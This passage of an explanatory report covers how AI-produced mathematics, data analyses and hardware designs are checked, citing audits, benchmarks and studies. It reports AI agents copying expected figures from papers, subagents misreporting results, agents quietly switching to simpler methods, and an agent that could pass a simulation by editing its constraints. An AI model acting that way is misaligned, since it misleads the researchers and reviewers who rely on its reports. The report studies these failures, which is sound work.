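Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without Lean proofs. If OpenAI tried to formalise every result, these could be more error-prone than a random sample, because a wrong proof is harder to formalise than a right one. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. He was not surprised that one error had spread to several papers.

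### What closer reading finds

Two smaller sets of AI proofs have had more attention from experts. First Proof is a collection of ten research problems from different specialties, which the mathematicians who set them had already solved. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

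Experts thought an OpenAI model's answers to at least five of ten math problems were likely to be correct, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, a summary written by software. They had at first thought the same of one more, but later judged it incorrect, so roughly one in six of their favourable first verdicts was wrong. The sample is tiny, but the conditions for checking were good because the problems were specialist, had known solutions and drew a lot of public attention. The headline of eWeek's newsletter article, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, presents as certain what the experts judged only likely.

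The other set is OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August. A model found the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the main results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports on the ten chapters. When it was written, no confirmed error in a main result remained.

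One apparent error had not survived because the reviewers, not the proof, were wrong. It concerned a game that players play n times at once. The manuscript considers a set D of rounds that the players have won, and a lemma requires their average chance of *losing* the remaining rounds to be above some number δ:

(1 / (n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ, summed over rounds i outside D

Here Wᵢ means winning round i, and the bar over it means not winning. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about the chance of winning. In an early audit, the auditors objected that the condition was reversed. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and there may be a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset page.

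During the review, the text that the auditors were checking diverged from the manuscript, so they rejected a correct step. Anyone who still cites that step as an error that human readers found in an OpenAI proof is relying on the withdrawn version.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four outcomes of a review, which are more informative than "accept" or "reject":

- a *confirmed error* is a false statement or invalid step that the reviewer has established, for instance with a counterexample;
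- an *unresolved gap* is a necessary step that lacks enough justification;
- an *expository omission* is a missing calculation that a reader can fill in without changing the claim;
- *verification incomplete* means the reviewer didn't check deeply enough to judge.

Two reviewers read the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which proposes a limit on the volume of certain convex shapes. Neither found an error. One recommended minor revision, and the other asked for major revision because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify independently. The first reviewer's milder recommendation doesn't resolve the second's doubts, which will remain until somebody works through those steps.

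The depth of checking varied elsewhere too. Three of the ten chapters had only one report. A reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but did not claim to have rederived every estimate. The 18 reports may come from fewer than 18 independent reviewers.

Other mathematicians provide a different kind of check when they use a result. The clearest case concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a grid in n dimensions that lies nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem is that even a rough answer, within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance, is hard to compute. A later preprint by Song claims that it is hard even within a factor of nearly n^(1/8). Any method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the definitions and assumptions match. Other follow-up papers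 add less:

| OpenAI's result | Later work | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Closest vector problem | A stronger theorem | Whether the definitions and assumptions match |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | A separate counterexample, one pair of groups | OpenAI's claim of an infinite family |
| Groups that are not "sofic" | Two papers that build further examples on the method | Each line of the original proof |
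| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | A description of when the volume reaches the limit | The proof of the limit itself |

The Ehrhart chapter most needs further checking, which the follow-up doesn't provide. The follow-up and the separate counterexample also disclose AI assistance, so they are independent of OpenAI's project but not of AI systems, including OpenAI's own models.

This audit can't show how often human readers miss errors. All ten main results already had complete Lean proofs, so there were probably few or no false theorems for the reviewers to find. Careless reviewers would have reported no errors either. The authors disclose that they organised the review project, contributed to it and used AI to help write the article.

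Another experiment also produced false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Claude Opus wrote proofs of geometrical propositions and an AI judge checked them for errors. Two of the researchers, who have mathematical training, reviewed all 29 items that the judge had flagged over three runs and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the AI's proof with a longer one by Heath and marked the case of a cube as missing. The proposition as stated didn't require that case, so the AI's proof was right to omit it.

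A critic who alleges an error has to point to a particular step, and anyone can recalculate a counterexample like Zheng's. False rejections are therefore fairly easy to correct if authors can reply and reviewers keep the record public. Missed errors can't be corrected this way because nobody knows which step to check.

### When good writing stops being evidence

Referees have long used the quality of the writing as a guide to the quality of the mathematics. An author who defines terms properly, anticipates objections and cites the right theorems has usually thought hard about the proof. Muddled notation suggests that the reasoning may be muddled too, so a referee knows where to look harder.

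To illustrate how much a referee's first impression of the writing can help, suppose that half of all submissions are wrong, and that 60% of the wrong ones are carelessly written, compared with 15% of the correct ones. Then only 32% of the carefully written submissions are wrong. If AI systems now write every submission in the same careful style, that figure rises to 50%, and the referee can no longer use the quality of the writing to judge which submissions are more likely to be wrong.

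References can also mislead a referee. A language model can invent a paper with a plausible title and author names, and a referee who doesn't look it up will take it as a sign that the manuscript's author knows the literature. Software can easily check whether a cited paper exists, but checking that it proves what it is cited for takes a reader with some knowledge of the subject.

Many of the OpenAI manuscripts are not well written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop", according to Infobae, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* relays an account by the mathematician Melissa Lee,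 whose senior colleague tried to read a paper on a problem that had long interested him. He found the paper so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee.

Some of those unreadable papers may be correct, since even a nearly incomprehensible argument may have a valid Lean proof behind it. Fluent arguments may also be wrong, so referees can no longer infer much from the writing about whether a theorem is true. They are still right to reject an unreadable paper as not ready to publish.

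The author's record is also less useful, because a referee hasn't had years of an unreleased model's papers from which to learn its strengths and weaknesses. The people who submit the model's work may not understand the proof well enough to answer questions. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised how AI companies had handled their results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

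Disclosure can restore part of what referees have lost. A referee who learns that no person has worked through a proof at least knows not to take its confident tone as a sign that someone is confident in it. Sienicki and Sienicki summarise the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published by a working group in June 2026, as emphasising transparency, human responsibility and independent verifiability. They propose that reviewers, too, should state which version they read, how deeply they checked it, what AI help they had and which steps they left open.

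### What only a reader can judge

The best defence of peer review is that it does more than find errors. Editors also use it to learn whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether it means what the author says. A proof assistant's kernel checks none of these things, so it accepts a correct proof even if the theorem is unimportant or was published decades ago.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, pointed out that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search. The false claim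 was that the solutions were new, so checking the proofs, by machine or by hand, would not have exposed it.

Reviewers also judge whether a paper properly credits earlier work. In OpenAI's August collection, one chapter proves new lower bounds on the amount of computation needed to find the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Its three reviewers were satisfied with the proofs but wanted the chapter to make clearer that the general methods were old and only their application to the permanent was new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also reported complaints about the collection's academic rigour.

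Judging significance takes similar knowledge. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with them. A correct answer to such a question may still be important, but a specialist has to work out why. Doing so may be the best use of a referee's time when a paper comes with a reliable formal proof.

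But the defence doesn't change the error figures from the BMJ. A referee who judges significance very well may still miss most of the serious errors, and a single verdict of "accept" doesn't show which of the two jobs the referee did well. Journals could report the two judgements separately, roughly as Sienicki and Sienicki separate the formal theorem, the published theorem and the achievement the author advertises.

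A dispute in theoretical physics shows how much can depend on the last of these. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind modern particle physics, exists. Another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks mathematicians to construct the theory rigorously and prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI presented its result as part of a solution. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month while they checked it.

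The committee released the Lean code first. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, then objected that the theorem was not the one the prize asks for. Its author argues that OpenAI had proved existence by *compactness*. Such an argument shows that a sequence of approximations must have some limit, much as infinitely many points in a closed box must crowd together somewhere, but it doesn't identify the limit or show that it has the properties physicists want. The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes such proofs unless they also establish such properties, which the post's author says OpenAI had not done.

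The blogger is a fierce critic of OpenAI, and his accusation of fraud covers much more than the mathematics. But anyone can check this objection against the prize's published rules. The objection would hold even if the Lean proof were correct and matched the manuscript exactly.

His next post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, came after the committee had published the manuscript and its assessments. He says the assessments of the pure Yang–Mills part mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims made in words, and he calls the assessments of the other parts highly incomplete. OpenAI had described one of these other parts as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. According to the post, the construction contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. A reader who knows the Standard Model can notice this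 omission without checking the manuscript line by line.

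## Re-running data analyses and computational experiments

In economics, machine learning and computational biology, programs produce most results, but readers usually judge them from a paper. An economist publishes a table of estimates with an argument about what they mean, and may also post the data and the script that produced the table. *Reproduction* means getting a study's reported results again from its own data and code, while *replication* means testing the finding again with new data.

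A reader who has the paper, the data and the script can ask four questions:

- Does the code run?
- Does it give the numbers in the paper?
- Does it implement the method that the paper describes?
- Does that method support the conclusion?

Running the code shows whether it works, and comparing its output with the paper shows whether the numbers match. Someone has to read both the code and the paper to find out whether the code implements the described method. People who know the subject have to judge whether the method supports the conclusion.

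### A script that drops the wrong people

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a training course raises earnings. Five hundred people take the course and five hundred don't. A year later, 450 people in each group report their monthly earnings, which are zero for anyone without a job. The survey records a missing answer as −9. According to the paper, the economist excluded only the people who didn't answer, and the script does this with one line:

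```
data = data[data.earnings > 0]
```

This removes the missing answers, but it also removes everyone who is out of work. The condition should have been `>= 0`.

Among the people who took the course, 405 have jobs and earn $1,900 a month on average. In the other group, 360 have jobs and earn $2,000. Because of a missing equals sign, the script leaves out the unemployed and compares these two averages, so the paper reports that training lowers earnings by $100 a month. With the unemployed included, the averages are $1,710 and $1,600, so the trained group earns $110 more.

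The script runs without an error, and anyone who reruns it gets −$100, as in the table. The mistake appears only when someone checks the code against the described method. The paper itself contains one clue, since the table would list 765 people while the description implies 900. A line in the script that stopped the program unless 900 people remained would have caught the mistake.

If the economist had written that the study covered only people with jobs, the code would match the paper, and the mistake would lie in the conclusion. Training can raise earnings by helping people find work, and a comparison of people who already have jobs leaves that out. Rerunning the code can't fix that omission, and it can't show whether the course caused the difference, since even the corrected figure could reflect greater motivation among the people who chose to take it.

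### How well AI agents reproduce results

Getting someone else's analysis to run can take a lot of work, because scripts refer to folders on the author's own computer or need old versions of software. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes an event where five teams spent several hundred person-hours reproducing trial results, including the time to learn the data.

AI agents have become good at re-running data analyses. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, such as reporting a particular coefficient. The agents were given each paper's data and code, with identifying details removed. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the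 papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Much of the gap came from broken file paths and missing packages, which Claude Code always repaired.

Repairing a script can also change its results, for instance if an agent replaces a missing variable with a similar one. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) therefore tests both whether repaired scripts run and whether they reproduce the original results.

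Alizadeh and colleagues' figures don't show how much of social science is reproducible, because the researchers kept only tasks for which three manual runs had given identical results, apart from ten special cases. In those ten, data or code was missing and the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents gave that answer every time.

When the agents also received the published paper, accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues then added a prompt that encouraged the agents to try other defensible analyses and pick the one closest to the published result. Codex fell to 60.0%, but Claude Code scored 70.0%. They attribute Claude Code's drop from 100% to 70% to the prompt, but its score was already down to 63.3% with the paper alone.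 With ten tasks and three runs of each, the difference between 63.3% and 70.0% is only two answers.

The paper helped Codex a little on the other tasks, mostly with getting the code running. A journal that uses an agent to check reproducibility could remove the results from the paper first, then compare them with the agent's results.

### Reproducing a result without finding its errors

An agent that can reproduce a table may not notice that the table is wrong. The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 288 participants, also researchers, to 103 teams for seven one-day events in 2024. Some teams used no AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

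Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and suggest further tests. At every event, two of the studies contained errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. They classed errors that could in theory affect the claims under test, such as merging two datasets incorrectly, as major.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
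|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. A journal that checked only whether the numbers matched would have rated the two kinds of team equally. AI-assisted teams may have missed more major errors because people who ask ChatGPT to explain a script read less of it themselves, but the experiment can't establish this.

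AI-led teams were worse than the others at finding real errors, but they did not report significantly more false ones. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and Brodeur and colleagues think their AI-led results are probably a lower bound. Alizadeh and colleagues' results suggest that newer agents have closed much of the gap in reproduction, but the tasks didn't involve finding errors. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) comes closer to measuring that, because it tests how well agents assess the reproducibility of 112 social science papers, some with known problems. The best reported accuracy was 36.6%, again with older models.

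### When the paper and the code differ

The faulty line in the training study is an example of a mismatch between a paper and its code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches, mostly in AI research, from user complaints on the code-hosting site GitHub and reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. In one, the paper describes a layer of a neural network that multiplies a signal by one learned number and adds another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't stop the program from running but means the layer can only shrink the signal and shift it upwards.

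Researchers gave the papers and code to 22 AI models and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the known ones. Models did worst when the code contained an important component that the paper left out. A model can look in the code for each step a paper describes, but code also contains many details that no paper would mention, and the model has to identify which of them matter.

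Most of the mismatches that the stronger models reported were real. The researchers compiled 129 mismatches in 20 papers, combining those they already knew about with others that three models had found and the researchers had confirmed. GPT-5 found 51.2% of these, and 88.0% of its reports were correct. A mismatch reported by such a model is therefore worth following up, but a model reporting none is weak evidence that the paper and the code agree. The 20 papers averaged more than six mismatches each, though they came from a collection chosen for having mismatches.

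AI research agents can create this problem. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI systems attempt four machine-learning projects from idea to paper. Three failed, and in all three the agents drifted from the planned method towards something simpler. One plan combined two published techniques for planning ahead in a simulated world. Training ran into computing limits after 1% of the steps, and the coding agent rewrote the script around a more familiar method. If the new script had worked and the paper had still described the original plan, reproducing the paper's numbers would not have revealed the change.

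*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also lists code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm as a known failure of these systems. It is hard to say how common this is. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that some evaluations of AI-written research code check only whether it runs. PaperBench, a test in which agents rebuild the experiments in machine-learning papers, checks the details, but it needs an expensive marking scheme for each paper. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent scored 27% on it, compared with 41% for human experts. These scores don't measure how often agents implement the wrong algorithm, because agents also lose marks for parts they never finished.

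### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined whether agents' work supports the conclusions they draw. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, with no way to look up the answer. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to ordinary conference review, which is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

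One project was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resembles the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and more money for computing.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. The researchers went through the logs and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The original authors nevertheless gave the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

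The main problem was the reasoning. In the project on tables, the agent tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agents' tests were also too small. If six signals all contain useful information but each test has only a 20% chance of detecting it, all six tests will fail about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26), and we learn nothing from them about signals that nobody tried.

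Both agents had AI reviewers that raised many of the same objections. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures. The new agent did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

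Two research questions are a small sample. The reviewers may have been harsher than ordinary referees, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the agent's own AI reviewer raised the same objection, that six failed signals don't prove that none exists, so this criticism probably wasn't just bias. Outsiders can't yet check the criticism, because Kirgis and colleagues withheld that agent's paper while the original one remained unpublished. They plan further runs with newer models, which may do better.

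### Code, seeds and traces

To check an AI system's research, a reader needs the final code, the random seeds and the execution trace. Many programs use random numbers, for example to set the starting values of a neural network. A *seed* is a number that determines which random numbers the program gets, so the same code with the same seed usually gives the same result. An *execution trace* is a log of what the system did, including failed runs.

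In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project. They found that 20 (83%) had released their code but only 9 (38%) had released seeds or execution traces. They advise more caution with some of their other figures, because a second person who classified the systems agreed less often on matters such as how autonomous they were.

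Releasing a seed lets others reproduce a score, but they may need a full trace to judge whether the score supports the claim. Suppose a researcher runs a new method with ten seeds and reports only the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average, so a method that is no better than its rival can look clearly better. Anyone could reproduce the inflated score exactly from the winning seed, but a full trace would also show the other nine runs. The 38% covers systems that released either seeds or traces, so the share with usable traces may be lower.

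### Why a rerun can confirm a mistake

A rerun repeats any mistake in the data or the script. Every team that reruns the training study will get −$100, which shows little more than that the economist copied the number correctly. Translating the script into another language, as Eigner and colleagues' toolchain does, can expose faults in the software, but it won't expose this mistake if the translation keeps `> 0`.

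Writing new code from the paper's description is a better test, as long as people treat a mismatch as a finding. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that writes code, compares the output with the published results and revises the code until they match. This makes sense when the paper is right, since most mismatches will be the AI's mistakes. In the training study, though, correct code would give +$110. The system would treat this as a failure and might keep revising until it dropped the unemployed and got the published −$100, which would hide the paper's error. Keeping the first result and a record of every revision would prevent this.

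Another approach is to redo the analysis with fresh choices. *Closing the Empirical Loop*, which presents an AI system that runs its own online experiments, reran one study five more times on the same research question and data. The analyses differed considerably, but the broad conclusions were the same. This is good evidence that the conclusions didn't depend on one set of choices, but weaker evidence that they are right, because a fault in the data or a tendency of the AI system could have affected every run.

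*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the results. Brodeur and colleagues did this after their pilot event, then listed their departures from the plan and labelled unplanned analyses as exploratory. Preregistration mainly helps readers see how many things the researchers set out to test. If none of 20 independent effects is real, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. A reader who knows there were 20 tests will be much less impressed by one success. Preregistration would also have put the training study's exclusion rule in writing, but the economist could still have mistyped it in the script.

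*Held-out data* is data that researchers set aside until they have settled on a result. If they test one lucky finding from those 20 tests on the held-out data, it has a 5% chance of passing again, so the overall chance of a false success falls from 64% to about 3%. As with withheld software tests, the protection weakens if people keep looking at the held-out results and revising their work. Held-out data wouldn't have helped in the training study, because the same script would have dropped the unemployed from that data too.

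Replication, with new participants or measurements, tests the conclusion much more directly. A team that reused the economist's script would repeat the mistake, but a team that wrote its own from the paper's description would probably find that training raises earnings. *Replication Markets* (2020) gives success rates of only 39% to 62% for large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences.

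A failed replication doesn't show what went wrong. The original result may have been a fluke, the new participants may differ from the original ones, the new study may have been too small, or the original code may be wrong. If the second team wrote its own script, running both scripts on both datasets is a quick way to check for coding errors before anyone collects more data.

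## Simulation, design codes and physical tests

Engineers and laboratory scientists can settle many questions by making something and testing it. They can load a beam to see whether it sags too far, or run a chip to see whether it works. But making things is slow and expensive, so most checking happens earlier, on a proxy such as a simulation, a calculation or the code that describes a circuit.

### Solving the equations, and choosing them

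People who simulate physical objects use "verification" more narrowly than this report has so far. *Verification* means checking whether the computer solved the equations correctly, and *validation* means checking whether they were the right equations for the real object. A simulation can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

Suppose an engineer uses finite-element analysis to find how far a steel beam will sag. The software divides the beam into short pieces, called elements, and calculates how they bend together. The beam is 6 metres long and carries a load w of 20 kilonewtons (roughly two tonnes) per metre, and its stiffness EI is 16,800 kN·m². In the building, its ends will rest on walls and be free to rotate, but the engineer has mistakenly told the software that they are clamped.

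When only bending is counted, a simple type of element gives a mid-span sag of 3.0 mm with 4 elements, 3.8 mm with 8, and 4.0 mm with both 16 and 32. The answer has converged and agrees with the textbook formula for a clamped beam, wL⁴/(384EI), where L is the length, so the software has solved its equations correctly.

If the beam's ends are free to rotate, its maximum deflection is 5wL⁴/(384EI), or 20.1 mm. The real beam therefore exceeds a common limit of 1/360 of its length, or 16.7 mm, although the simulated beam passes easily. Using more elements won't correct the error, because the results will still converge on the deflection of the simulated beam.

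| Model | Computed sag | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct supports, fine mesh | 20.1 mm | No fault |
| Correct supports, 4 elements | 18.1 mm | Using more elements |
| Clamped ends, fine mesh | 4.0 mm | Comparing the model with the drawings, or loading the beam |

A load test is the most direct form of validation, but a model can match a test for the wrong reason. If the engineer measured 20.1 mm and cut the clamped model's stiffness to a fifth, the model would match the measured deflection exactly. It would still put the greatest bending at the ends of the beam, where the real beam has none. Measuring the rotation at the ends as well would expose the error.

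Verification failures can also be disastrous. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while its builders were lowering it for a test. Investigators found that the finite-element analysis had underestimated the shear forces in some of the walls by almost half, because the elements there were too coarse and badly shaped. The walls were too thin and had too little steel where it was needed. A finer analysis afterwards predicted failure close to the depth at which it happened.

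An AI agent that revises a design until it passes a simulation could make either mistake. Clamping the ends reduces the beam's computed sag to a fifth, so an agent that can edit the supports has an easy way to pass. Whoever assigns the task should specify the supports and loads and prevent the agent from changing them, just as they would prevent a coding agent from editing its tests.

### Checking a chip before anyone makes it

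Engineers design digital chips by writing code in a language such as Verilog, usually at the *register-transfer level* (RTL), which describes what the circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle. Before the chip is manufactured, they can simulate this code, prove it equivalent to another version of the design, or prove that it has particular properties. The chip industry calls all three verification.

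A simulation needs a testbench, which serves as the harness and oracle do in a software test. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard kind, in which a reference model produces the expected outputs. The timing of an output can matter as well as its value, unlike in most software tests.

Timing is a common source of false rejections. If a specification lets a circuit take either three or five clock cycles to answer, and the reference model takes three, a cycle-by-cycle comparison will reject a correct five-cycle circuit. The slower circuit may even be better because it takes up less space. Wu, Gokmen and their co-authors avoid this problem by matching each answer to the input that produced it, regardless of when the answer arrives.

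Testbenches can also miss many faults. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied mutation testing to RTLLM v2.0, a popular set of 50 hardware designs for testing AI models, by introducing 775 small faults into the 46 designs that could be run. The supplied testbenches caught 440 (57%), and another 15 faults made the simulation run too long to give a result. The median detection rate per design was 74%, but it was 61% among the third of designs with the most faults to find, which are larger, more complicated circuits where a good testbench matters most.

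Three testbenches missed every fault, and in two cases these included an inversion of the circuit's main output, which turned every 0 into a 1. In another design, which Bhadra excluded from the count, the reference solution failed its own testbench because it got 123 divided by 123 wrong. Bhadra, an independent researcher, ran everything on a single simulator. When he applied his standard to his own set of 60 designs, 14 of his testbenches fell short of the required 95%.

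*Equivalence checking* doesn't use test inputs. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) describes how software joins the new circuit and a trusted one into a combined circuit, called a miter, which feeds both the same inputs and signals whether all their outputs agree. A solver then looks for an input that makes them disagree. If it proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent for every input. If it finds one, the engineer can use that input to investigate the difference.

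Circuits with memory take more work to check because their output depends on earlier inputs. The solver has to show that two circuits agree after a reset, and that if they have agreed so far, they will also agree in the next cycle. Ghorab and colleagues applied this reasoning over 30 cycles and warn that faults that take longer to appear may go undetected.

*EquivFusion* (2026) gives an example in which a solver compared a circuit with the machine-learning calculation it was meant to perform and found that the two differed when outputs were 32 bits wide. The circuit was sign-extending intermediate values, which means lengthening a number by copying its leftmost bit. This is correct for signed numbers, where eight 1s stand for −1, but it changes the value of an unsigned 255, which is also written as eight 1s. A testbench that tried only small positive numbers could easily have missed such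 a fault.

Equivalence checking depends on a trusted circuit, and a new design may not have one. Engineers can instead write individual properties, such as "every request receives an answer within four cycles", and have software try to prove them. For each property, the software finds a proof, a counterexample or neither. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI model turns each counterexample into an ordinary simulation test, so that engineers can confirm the fault in their usual environment. The procedure sets aside properties that the software could neither prove nor refute within its time limit, and the circuit may well violate some of them.

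A proof can also be worthless. If no request can ever reach the circuit, the software will prove that every request receives an answer, much as Lean accepts a theorem whose conditions cannot be satisfied. Engineers guard against these *vacuous* proofs by checking that the "if" part of the property can happen. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes an AI-generated property that this check might miss. The property samples the clock signal at the same moment that the clock triggers the property's evaluation. It may be valid code and provable, but it tests nothing about the design.

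### How good AI-written hardware code is

In each of 1,114 tasks, Ghorab and colleagues removed one module from a real circuit design and had AI models rebuild it from the surrounding code. The designs came from Tiny Tapeout, a project that lets hobbyists, students and researchers have small circuits manufactured. When the models' code compiled, it passed the designs' own testbenches 95–97% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote code that compiled in 87% of tasks but was provably equivalent to the original in only 23%.

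So only about 27% of its compiled modules were equivalent. Counting all the others as wrong would give testbenches that pass 95% of compiled code a miss rate of at least 93%, far worse than the estimates for software. This overstates the miss rate, because the models had no written specification and a module can differ from the original in ways that don't matter. But the testbenches were plainly poor. The median one exercised 67% of the design and contained a single assertion, a line that checks a result.

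*RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also graded by equivalence. The best of eight models could describe a circuit in words and rebuild it correctly from that description about 23% of the time. The best score for repairing real faults was about 12%, compared with nearly 88% for writing small circuits on VerilogEval, an older benchmark. A repair had to be equivalent to the developer's fix, so some good repairs may have failed.

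Newer systems do much better when they have a written specification and tools for testing their work. In the study by Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra got between 95.7% and 99.4% of circuits right on three older benchmarks and 85.0% on 60 harder ones. The study checked the circuits by simulation, using random inputs and others that a solver picked to reach unusual cases. This was much more thorough than a typical testbench but did not prove the circuits correct.

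A circuit that computes the right answers may still be too large, slow or power-hungry to be worth making. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) compared 32 models' pass rates in simulation with a quality score that also reflects how their circuits compare with an expert's. On average, the pass rate was 7.5 points higher than the quality score. The models' ranking also depended on the measure, with GPT-5.4-Pro ninth by pass rate but second by quality score.

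Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent from the company Verkor took a processor from a 219-word list of requirements to a layout ready for manufacture in 12 hours. They call the design verified and say it meets its timing targets at 1.48 GHz. These results come from software, and nobody had made the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*.

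A cheaper physical test uses a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. They can load a design onto it and run real programs within hours. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that improved a processor by using measurements from an FPGA board to decide what to change next. A person set the goals and approved the work. An FPGA can expose faults in the logic, but its speed and power use differ from those of the final chip.

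### When the first chips come back

Despite many automated checks, few chip developers report that their chips work the first time. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey run with the Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most reported several rounds of manufacture before production.

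Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in showing that verification is hard. The figures are also self-reported and unaudited. The survey had 320 participants from custom-chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people if everyone answered the question. Many worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

Siemens described the 2024 figure as the lowest in more than twenty years. But the survey began recruiting people differently that year, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against treating the earlier results as equivalent. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable because both surveys used the new recruitment method.

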